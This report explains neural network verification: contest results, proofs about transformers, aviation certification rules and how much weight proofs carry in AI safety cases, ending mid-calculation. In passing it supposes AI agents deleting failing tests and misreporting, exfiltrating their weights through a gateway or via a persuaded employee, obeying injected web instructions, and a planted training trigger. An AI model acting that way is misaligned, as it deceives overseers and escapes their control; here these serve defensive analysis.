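*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a tool that could verify the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. Some proofs took seconds, some took days, and some never finished. The ACAS Xu properties are now a standard set of 186 problems in VNN-COMP, an annual contest for neural network verification tools. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

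*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
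|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

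The properties of the aircraft-part networks include rules such as "if the sensor readings are in this range, the predicted life must be in that range". The other image properties are forms of local robustness. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it was not the hardest to verify, partly because some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change. A headline such as "researchers verify a network with 138 million parameters" is therefore not very informative without the property they verified.

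Much of the success comes from branching, which means splitting a problem into cases. A deliberately simple tool in Ladner and colleagues' contest used straight-line bounds without branching, and it proved only 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code.

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 problems from a smaller set (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It solved 129 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems that year and 160 in 2026. On the small transformers, it solved 125 problems in 2025 and 123 in 2026, so there was no visible progress on the type of network closest to a frontier AI model.

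Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that researchers trained this way. The best one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, classified 85% of the test images correctly, while ordinary classifiers get well over 95% right. α,β-CROWN proved that its classifications were both correct and robust at ε = 2/255 for 60% of the images. The two classifiers trained for ε = 8/255 were both less than 58% accurate. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempted proofs ran for 1,000 seconds without an answer, which adds up to about 35 days of computing.

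### Wrong answers from verification tools

Under DO-333, an applicant could not use most of these tools for certification credit without more evidence that they are sound. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of problems in which every property was false but the counterexamples were hard to find. One tool reported proofs of 18 of these false properties, and another reported proofs of 12. In the main track in 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one. Some of these errors were invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs.

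Floating-point rounding is part of the problem, because many tools assume exact real arithmetic. In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. A laboratory that proved a property of a network on one kind of chip might therefore have to show that it still holds on the chips used to serve customers, much as DO-333 requires for compiled code.

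In the long term, the organisers aim to make each tool produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Rocq checks the proofs about operating systems and libraries.

### Why no method is fast on every network

The *Reluplex* paper also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Here a solution is a counterexample, and checking it takes one run of the network. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a method that was fast on all networks could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have had no known fast method for decades.

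This is because a network can encode 3-SAT, the puzzle of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds. If the network has one such neuron for each clause and outputs 1 minus their sum, the output reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A few more neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the output never reaches 1 then amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution. VNN-COMP uses networks of this kind, with known answers, to test its tools.

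Until recently, many researchers went beyond NP-completeness and assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Through the encoding above, the hypothesis implied that the hardest verification problems also need exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, which removes the argument for exponential time. *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions the result among a run of AI solutions to open problems.

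It does not affect the NP-completeness result, which never depended on the hypothesis, and whether NP-complete problems can be solved quickly remains open. It also doesn't provide a practical verification tool. A running time of 2^(n/log₂ n), for example, grows more slowly than any exponential, but for a million variables it is still about 2^50,000. To use a 3-SAT algorithm on a network, an engineer would have to translate every multiplication into logic, and the resulting formula would probably have far more variables than the network has neurons. For now, loose bounds and the number of splits are still the practical limits.

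### Proofs about transformers and language models

Frontier language models are transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of simple ReLU networks. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention mechanism repeatedly takes weighted averages of the numbers that represent them. A function called softmax computes the weights so that they add up to 1.

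Suppose there are two tokens, each with the value 10, and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted average is always 10. But a method that ignores the fact that the weights add up to 1 calculates a range from 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 8 to 0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 12. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) tackles this source of error by optimising over the softmax exactly, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) is another attempt to get usable guarantees for attention.

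The transformers in VNN-COMP are tiny, with two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. They classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 robustness properties in 2026, compared with 123 for the overall winner. No other tool found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. But the designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that this set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so its result needs independent checking.

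*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests larger models: BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, which has 124 million. For GPT-2, the researchers tried to show that the model's choice of next token stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change slightly. Their method estimates how far the output can move and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases at ε = 0.002, but some of the certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified only 40%, and no certificates were found to be wrong in the 450 cases tested. Because the researchers justified that factor by testing it, the result is weaker than a proof.

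The neighbourhood is also very small. Changing one word of a prompt usually moves the numbers that represent it by much more than 0.002, so even a perfect certificate would not cover a rephrased question. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and some openly published models now have about 8,000 times as many parameters.

A developer can bring verification closer to real language by verifying a small filter instead of the language model. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers generated rephrasings of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing the resulting numbers. The tools then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning tool proved this in 418 of the 1,080 cases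 and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs do not cover the language model, and a rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

A developer might also want to prove how often a network is right overall. The obvious method is to run it on every possible input. If the task is to pick the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, this takes about 16.8 million runs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so testing every eight-token prompt would take about 4 × 10^37 runs.

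Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten such proofs by first working out how the network does its task. They used transformers with a single attention layer, trained to pick the largest number from a short list. An explanation might be that attention puts nearly all its weight on the largest number and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. A proof can then check how attention treats each combination of the last number, the largest number and one smaller number, instead of checking every possible list. With 64 possible numbers, there are at most 262,144 such combinations.

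*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is poor, the guaranteed accuracy will be low but still valid. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, and that more understanding allowed shorter proofs.

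The main obstacle was "structureless errors", small leftovers in the weights that the explanation does not account for. Suppose there are 100 of them, each of which can shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If the directions are random, the total shift will typically be about 1. But a proof has to allow for all 100 shifting the score in the same direction, for a total of 10, which may be more than the right answer's lead over the others. The problem gets worse as errors pass from one part of the network to the next.

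Follow-up work has still used small networks. Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned the multiplication table of a mathematical group. They proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time that trying every input would take. This bound is impressive for the method but weak for safety, since the other 5% of inputs could include the dangerous ones. Jaburi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the proofs easier by training networks further until the networks matched the explanations of them.

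### "Does not deceive" has no agreed formal statement

Even a tool that could handle the largest language models would need a property to prove. A laboratory might want to prove that its model does not deceive users, and could try to define deception in several ways.

A formal specification that rules out deception could require that the model never output a false sentence. This would need a formal test of truth for every sentence, and it would count honest mistakes as deception. It would also miss some deception that uses only true sentences, such as when a coding agent deletes the tests its program fails and then reports "all remaining tests pass".

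The laboratory could instead require that the model never output a sentence that it internally represents as false. Somebody would then have to specify which patterns of numbers inside the network count as representing a sentence as false. Researchers can train a small classifier to detect these patterns, but the proof would be about the classifier's output, and the classifier may be wrong.

Defining deception by whether the user ends up with a false belief would require a formal model of the user. Proving local robustness would not rule out deception, since a model that deceived people in the same way in response to every similar prompt would be perfectly robust. The difficulty of defining deception formally is one reason researchers disagree about how far AI safety can rest on proof, and faster computers will not solve it.

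### Proving something weaker

Some useful properties can be stated without defining the right answer. One is that a larger input never produces a smaller output, which matters for networks that estimate how many records a database search will return. VNN-COMP includes such properties for networks with up to 37 million parameters, and the contest's winner proved all 194 of them. VNN-COMP's new specification language can also express relations between two networks, such as that a compressed copy of a model always gives nearly the same output as the original. Current tools could not prove this for a frontier model.

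Another approach is to put a limit on the probability of failure instead of guaranteeing the model's behavior on every input. If a developer tests 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failure, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This works for a model of any size, but at a billion prompts a day, a rate below that limit could still mean up to 300,000 failures a day. It also offers little protection against an attacker, who does not choose prompts at random.

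Randomized smoothing gives some protection against attackers as well. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and take the most common answer. If one answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the original image can alter the result. The margin is estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The method only requires running the network, so it worked on a full-sized image classifier that exact methods could not handle. However, it has to run the network many times for each answer, and adding noise to a sentence is less natural than adding it to a photo.

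*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to the text a model generates. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible replies to a prompt form a tree. A model checker can explore this tree and calculate the probability that a reply has some property, such as containing a forbidden word. The number of branches grows so quickly that the check has to be bounded. Considering ten tokens at each step gives 10^20 possible replies of 20 tokens. Each result applies to only one prompt.

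Gross and colleagues suggest that typical-case guarantees based on heuristic arguments might overcome the problem of structureless errors. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, has developed this idea. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming its parts are unrelated unless somebody has shown a connection. For the 100 leftover errors, it would estimate a total shift of about 1, whereas a proof has to allow for 10.

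Such an estimate could be far more useful than a bound too loose to prove anything, but new information can overturn it. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only when a prompt contains three rare words together, because somebody planted that trigger during training. Someone using a heuristic argument that missed the connection would multiply the three small probabilities and conclude that the danger was negligible. That conclusion would be badly wrong if whoever planted the trigger used it.

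## How is aviation preparing to certify neural networks?

EASA does not yet accept neural networks in the two most critical levels of aircraft software. EASA, the FAA and a joint committee of two standards bodies are working out how to approve them in less critical software. In autumn 2026, EASA's rules were still proposals, and the FAA was still deciding case by case.

### Where DO-178C stops working

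DO-178C relies on written requirements for what each part of a program should do. Suppose a network estimates how many more hours a bearing can run from measurements such as vibration. A high-level requirement might be that 95% of estimates fall within 50 hours of the truth. For ordinary software, engineers would break this down into low-level requirements and trace each line of code to one of them. But the network's behaviour depends on weights set by training, and no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37 rather than 0.36. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) identifies this as a basic obstacle to certification. An applicant can still trace the code that multiplies inputs by weights, but the same code could run a network with a different purpose.

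Structural coverage also tells an applicant very little about a network. The small network used earlier to illustrate interval bounds had three lines:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
y  = h1 - h2
```

One test runs all three lines. Even if ReLU is counted as containing a decision, the input (1, 2) covers both outcomes, because x1 + x2 is 3 and x1 − x2 is −1. The result is *y* = 3, and it would still be 3 if the last line wrongly added h2, so the faulty network would pass the test despite full coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can also reach 100% coverage on a deep network.

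Training data partly replaces requirements. The bearing network learns from records of bearings that ran until they failed. A record with 500 hours entered instead of 50 is like a mistyped requirement. If every bearing in the records wore out normally, the network has no examples of failure from contaminated oil, which is like a missing requirement. More training won't reveal the gap, so somebody who knows about bearings has to notice it.

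SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee described the mismatch with existing standards in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021).

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's main proposal is a process called learning assurance. The applicant has to show, with enough confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The network must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to data it did not train on, and be robust.

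Engineers often draw software development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through verification. EASA adds a second V for the learning process, which makes a W. For the bearing network, the applicant would have to provide roughly the following evidence.

| Stage | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Requirements | How accurate the estimates must be, and for which bearings, speeds and temperatures |
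| Data | The records cover those conditions and have correct labels |
| Training | Which data and settings produced this version of the network |
| Verification | The network is accurate on separate data and copes with small disturbances |
| Implementation | The version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one that engineers trained |

The last stage resembles property preservation in DO-333. Developers often store a network's weights less precisely so that the network fits on a small computer, and this can change its outputs. EASA wants the applicant to document every such conversion and show that it does no harm.

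EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how well the network generalises. The limit of about 0.03% on the failure rate, from 10,000 random tests without a failure, is a simple example. It holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the inputs the network will receive in service. Applicants must also explain the network's outputs well enough for engineers to investigate faults and users to judge its advice. If they can't fully explain the network's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures.

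EASA developed these ideas in a series of concept papers. The latest draft (EASA, 2026), released in June for comment until August, adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and systems that may operate with no person present. The formal rules cover less so far. EASA's first proposal, published in November 2025, covers only AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, which is supposed to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was planned for 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*) but had not appeared by September.

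### The joint standard

The joint committee is writing a standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. Both regulators have taken part, and EASA's first proposal refers to the draft.

The draft treats the network and the data processing around it as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. This matters because a network with correct weights can still give wrong answers, for example if engineers trained it on images with the colours in the order red, green, blue and the aircraft's camera software supplies blue first. Once the constituent has met its own objectives, DO-178C still applies to the software that implements it.

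The first issue of the SAE International and EUROCAE standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, according to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). An applicant can't use it if the safety assessment assigns an assurance level above C. The slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, so a network that is sometimes wrong can still comply if the aircraft system tolerates its errors.

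When the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) put the target back to the third quarter. The items listed alongside Taylor (2026) in *NEWSblog September 2026* include several draft standards but not this one, which is weak evidence of another delay.

The regulators also have reservations. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its own rulemaking, and wants it to keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft. The FAA objects that the draft focuses more on how developers build a network than on the finished network. Critics of DO-178C have long made a similar complaint about conventional software. The complaint is stronger for neural networks, because even careful training produces thousands or millions of numbers that a reviewer can't read as they would read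 code.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out principles instead of detailed rules. Applicants should use existing certification methods except where those clearly don't work, and should start with uses that can do little harm. Designers remain responsible for what their systems do, and the FAA warns against treating AI as a person. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, whose training has finished, from "learning" systems, which change in service, and will address learned systems first.

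Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. A small network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The network is Level D software because the pilot makes the decision. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The network got no concession for being only one part of a larger program.

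This was a sensible first case but an unusually easy one, because the network replaced an algorithm that engineers could presumably run to find the right answer for any test. Nobody has such an algorithm for checking a network that recognises runways in fog.

For future applications, the FAA wants requirements for six characteristics of the finished network:

- its precision on the modelling data
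- its behaviour inside and outside its operating conditions
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its output
- its sensitivity to changes in the input
- the completeness of the data

The list doesn't require proof, but a verification tool could put a firm bound on sensitivity. Expected error and confidence are statistical, so testing suits them better.

### What Collins proved about a bearing

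EASA looked at formal methods more directly in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a joint study with Collins completed in 2023. The study used a real version of the bearing network, which estimates the remaining life of bearings in airborne equipment so that mechanics on the ground can plan maintenance. EASA reports that formal methods, with some supporting statistics, helped to check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

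*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) expresses such requirements mathematically. Stability, a form of local robustness, means that a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the estimate. For example, the rule might be that a 1% error in the vibration readings can shift the estimate by at most ten hours. Monotonicity here means that if a reading that indicates damage goes up and nothing else changes, the predicted life must not go up. An engineer can write both rules without knowing how long any particular bearing will last.

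These rules are still weak specifications, since a network that always predicted 100 hours would satisfy both. So the applicant also needs to test the network's accuracy.

Both rules should ideally hold for every possible input, but the researchers reduced them to a representative set of smaller problems that existing tools could handle. Inputs outside the chosen regions therefore have no guarantee. The aircraft-part problems in VNN-COMP come from the same line of work. The 2026 winner's refutations of 17 properties are also useful, because each gives the engineer a specific set of readings for which the network breaks the rule.

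According to EASA's summary, the study found that applicants can use formal methods to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key objectives in EASA's second concept paper. The study does not recommend specific methods or tools. Collins Aerospace (2023) described formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for key objectives, meaning a method that EASA expects to accept. That is encouraging, but Collins had an interest in the outcome, and its slides mention positioning the company as a leader in the field. EASA says that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

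EASA fed the results into a larger research project, MLEAP, which examined data, generalisation and robustness. EASA chose three test cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, avoiding collisions between drones, and inspecting aircraft with cameras. Only collision avoidance, which used ACAS Xu, has both a small number of inputs and rules that engineers can state exactly. For speech and images, a proof of robustness would not show whether the system had transcribed the words correctly or detected a crack.

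EASA applies a different test to AI tools that help people do safety work. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that a tool might not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An AI that writes proofs for a separate proof checker seems to meet this condition, provided people also check the statements being proved.

### A simple program that can overrule the network

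An applicant can also use a network without formally verifying it by putting a simple program, called a run-time monitor, between the network and the controls. The monitor hands control to a backup before the network can cause harm. Engineers then prove that the monitor works.

Suppose a network is flying an uncrewed aircraft that must stay at least 500 feet above the ground. Let *h* be its height in feet and *v* its rate of descent in feet per second. The backup can slow the descent by 10 feet per second every second, so it needs *v*²/20 feet to stop it. The aircraft can still recover if:

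> h − v²/20 ≥ 500

The monitor checks once a second. Suppose the network can speed up the descent by at most 10 feet per second in that time. At worst, the aircraft loses *v* + 5 feet before the next check and is then descending at *v* + 10. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control only if:

> h − (v + 5) − (v + 10)²/20 ≥ 500

At a descent rate of 30 feet per second, the subtracted terms are 35 and 80, so the monitor takes over below 615 feet.

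The proof is short. If the second condition holds, the aircraft will still be able to recover a second later, whatever the network does. If the condition fails, the backup takes over immediately and stops the descent at or above 500 feet. An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state therefore never drops below 500 feet. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds whether the network has a hundred parameters or a hundred billion.

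The monitor's protection depends on the height sensor, the backup and the assumed limits on the aircraft's motion. A monitor that relied on a single faulty sensor could cause an accident, as the 737 MAX software did. A monitor with very wide safety margins would repeatedly take over when nothing was wrong, so the operator would get little benefit from the network.

A larger problem is that somebody has to define danger using quantities that a simple program can measure. Height is easy to measure, but a monitor checking a network's report that a runway is clear would need to recognise obstacles itself, and it would no longer be simple. There must also be a safe action to fall back on.

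Bezzecchi and colleagues list monitors and formal analysis of networks among the methods being studied for meeting EASA's objectives. But adding a monitor doesn't necessarily reduce the evidence needed for the network. EASA doesn't lower a network's assigned level merely because it is part of a larger system.

### How far the limits are from a general-purpose model

The rules now taking shape are for networks much narrower than a frontier AI model.

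| Limit in aviation | General-purpose model |
|---|---|
| The network stops learning before it enters service | Developers can fix the weights of each version, but every new version needs new evidence |
| It learns only from labelled examples | Developers also train it to predict text and use reinforcement learning |
| It has one function, such as recommending an altitude | Users can ask it to do almost anything |
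| The applicant declares its operating conditions | Nobody can list every prompt, document and tool it will encounter |
| A person makes or oversees the decisions | An agent may take many actions without anyone checking each one |
| Its failure can have at most a major effect (Level C) | Safety cases are partly about preventing catastrophes |

Freezing the weights is the easiest limit for an AI laboratory to adopt, but it achieves less there than in aviation. The bearing network always receives the same kinds of measurements, but an agent with frozen weights may read a web page containing new instructions and do something its developers never tested.

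Operating conditions are much harder to specify for a frontier model than for a bearing. An engineer can list the speeds and temperatures at which a bearing will run, then check whether the data covers them. A laboratory could restrict a model to questions on one subject, such as tax, but people can phrase those questions in countless ways or hide other requests inside them.

The draft standard's limit on severity rules out the cases that matter most for frontier AI. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched concerns events with 1,000 or more deaths, which is worse than the loss of most airliners. A network whose failure could cause a much smaller accident would already be out of scope. Regulators have not yet agreed what evidence would be enough to certify networks for such uses, but they have not shown that networks can never be safe enough.

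A laboratory could come closer to meeting these limits with a small filter that is trained on labelled examples, then frozen, and only decides whether to block a request. Its developers would still have to specify what kinds of text it must handle, and an attacker would look for the kinds they left out.

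## How much weight can a partial proof carry in a safety case?

A partial proof can lower the risk from an AI system by at most the share that comes from the hazard it addresses. The reduction is usually somewhat smaller, because getting from a theorem to a safety claim takes several steps, most of which depend on judgement.

### From a theorem to a safety claim

Suppose a laboratory runs an AI agent on a closed group of computers and proves that all data leaving them passes through one gateway. The laboratory uses the proof to support the claim that the agent will not cause a catastrophe by copying its own weights to an outside computer. The table lists what must be true for the proof to reduce the overall risk by much.

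| What must be true | How it could be false here |
|---|---|
| The proof checker is right | A bug in the checker lets through a false step |
| The model matches the system | The formal model leaves out a network card that can send data by itself |
| The assumptions hold in use | A technician connects the computers to the office network |
| The specification rules out the hazard | The agent sends the weights out through the gateway, a little at a time |
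| The hazard is a large enough share of the risk | The agent could do most of its possible harm without copying itself |

Lee and colleagues propose similar criteria for judging formal evidence, including soundness, the match between the model and the real system, and coverage of the critical properties. They don't explain how to turn these criteria into a degree of confidence.

The proof checker is the easiest part to trust. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the AI try again. People have since begun to worry that an AI might exploit a flaw in the checker. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this possibility now comes up in discussions of new Lean proofs, and that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate the proofs.

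It is harder to be sure that the formal model matches the system. Proofs about compiled programs, such as those by Anthropic and Theorem, take the compiler out of the trusted base. Keles welcomes this but considers the remaining trusted base "huge", since it still includes models of the processor and of how Linux runs programs.

The specification probably needs the most thought, and Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move there once AI could write the proofs. The gateway theorem would be true even if the agent sent all its weights through the gateway. A better specification might be that no more than 1 gigabyte leaves per day. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, copying them out would take about 1,000 days, even if the agent sent nothing else. Compression could shorten this, but probably not to a few days. Proving this limit doesn't require a definition of a suspicious message, because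 the gateway only has to count the data leaving.

Software can also be dangerous even when it matches its specification, as it was on the 737 MAX. Rushby gives the example of a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340-600. Two computers managed the fuel, and the software gave control to whichever seemed healthier. Both had faults, and the one in control could no longer send commands. The backup did not step in because the two computers had not both reported failure, and an engine lost power for lack of fuel. Rushby calls this software correct but imperfect, because perfect software, in his sense, never has a critical failure, however long it runs.

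### How much risk remains

Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and copying itself over the network accounts for 20% of that risk (both numbers are invented). A flawless proof that the agent can't copy itself this way would leave the other 80% of the risk, or a 1 in 1,250 chance per year.

Suppose that reviewers put the chance of an error at 0.1% for the checker, 2% for the model, 3% for the assumptions and 5% for the specification. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most the sum, about 10%, even if the errors tend to occur together. If any error would make the proof worthless, up to a tenth of the 20% reduction in risk is lost, and up to 82% of the original risk remains.

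More work on the proof would then achieve very little. Halving each of those doubts would reduce the remaining risk by one percentage point, while a much cruder measure that halved the risk from everything else would reduce it by 40 points. But if copying accounted for 95% of the risk, other hazards would leave only 5% and doubts about the proof would leave up to 9.5%, so the laboratory should put its effort into the proof.

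An agent might also look for another path when one is blocked. If it can't use the network, it might persuade an employee to carry the data out. If a quarter of the blocked risk moved to other paths, 85% of the total risk would remain even with a flawless proof.

In a real safety case, somebody would have to estimate these shares with little evidence. Feakins and colleagues observe that it is still unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should list, let alone how likely each one is. A reviewer can check a proof by rerunning it on a computer, but can't check a figure like 20% that way.

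### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence about which of these steps fail in practice. It examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and file errors, and found 16 bugs.

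| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program was verified |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could carry out a request twice if the network duplicated a packet |
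| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with each other, are notoriously hard to get right. The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They found many such bugs when they analysed known bugs in mature distributed systems without proofs. So the proofs seem to have worked very well for the part they covered.

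Most of the bugs came from mistaken assumptions about the unverified surroundings. Chapar's algorithm depended on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat packets. A single lost packet could prevent users of one server from ever seeing an update. In Verdi, a user could hide an extra command inside a request, which caused the server to give wrong answers to later requests. A gateway that reads text written by an AI agent could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

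The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the code where verified and unverified parts meet. Fonseca and colleagues also built tests for this code that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The exact numbers deserve limited weight because the study covered only three prototypes. It also excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so the absence of reported bugs there is not evidence that there were none. Newer proofs that cover a whole compiled program leave less room for bugs like those in the shim layer. They still rely on assumptions, however, because the same mistakes about files and networks can now occur in the formal model of Linux.

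Reputation used to provide some protection against weak specifications. Keles points out that other researchers reviewed famous projects such as seL4 and CompCert in depth and built further verified systems on them, and that even these had bugs. AI has since increased the volume of "formally verified" software, by Keles's rough guess a thousandfold. A new proof used in a safety case will rarely have had years of outside scrutiny.

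### What testing can support

The limits of testing are easier to calculate. If a system fails once in every 1,000 uses on average, the chance that it gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. In general, *n* such trials support an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so it takes about 3 million to support a limit of one in a million.

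Test results hold only for inputs like those in the trials, so they reveal little about how the model would respond to an attacker's requests, and the model may behave differently outside the tests. A proof about the gateway avoids both problems because it covers anything the model tries to send.

Proofs and tests also support different kinds of claim. Trials without a failure put an upper limit on how often that failure happens. If reviewers are 90% confident in a proof, they can be 90% confident that the failure it rules out will never happen, but they don't know how often it would happen if the proof were worthless. The tested rate is probably more useful for minor errors. If a single failure could be catastrophic, a rate of 1 in 1,000 is far too high, and even a rather doubtful proof may be better evidence.

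A laboratory can combine a proof with tests, which can reduce the doubts about the proof. If a wrong assumption would cause a failure in 1% of ordinary runs, 3,000 runs without a failure practically rule it out. But if the assumption fails only when somebody sends one particular message, those runs provide almost no information about it.

Keles is optimistic about formal verification but finds a bug report easier to believe than an announcement of a verified system. A reader can check a bug report directly, whereas a proof covers every case, so one mistake in a definition can undo it, and few readers can find that mistake. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

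### Combining a tested component with a proved one

Engineers often back up a complicated component with a simpler one. Rushby warns against multiplying the two failure rates to estimate how often both fail, because when one component fails, the case is probably difficult and the other is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1% of cases are difficult, and each component fails on a tenth of those and on none of the easy ones. Each component then fails once in 1,000 cases, and multiplying those rates gives one joint failure in a million. But even if their failures on difficult cases are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000 cases (1% × 10% × 10%).

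Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed that multiplication is valid if one component is "possibly perfect", meaning so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may well contain no fault. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable engineering could have produced, and defining the probability of perfection as the fraction that would never fail. A formal proof can raise this probability, which is how Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, connects proofs of correctness to the probabilities engineers need to assess a whole system.

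Here is an invented example. An AI agent handles a company's payments. Component A is an AI monitor that reads each proposed payment and misses one fraudulent payment in 1,000. Component B is a short program that refuses to pay any account the company has not approved. B comes with a proof, and reviewers put the chance that it is imperfect at 1 in 100. A fraudulent payment goes through only if both components fail:

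```
P(A and B fail) = P(A and B fail | B imperfect) × P(B imperfect)
                ≤ P(A fails | B imperfect) × P(B imperfect)
                = P(A fails) × P(B imperfect)
                = 10^-3 × 10^-2
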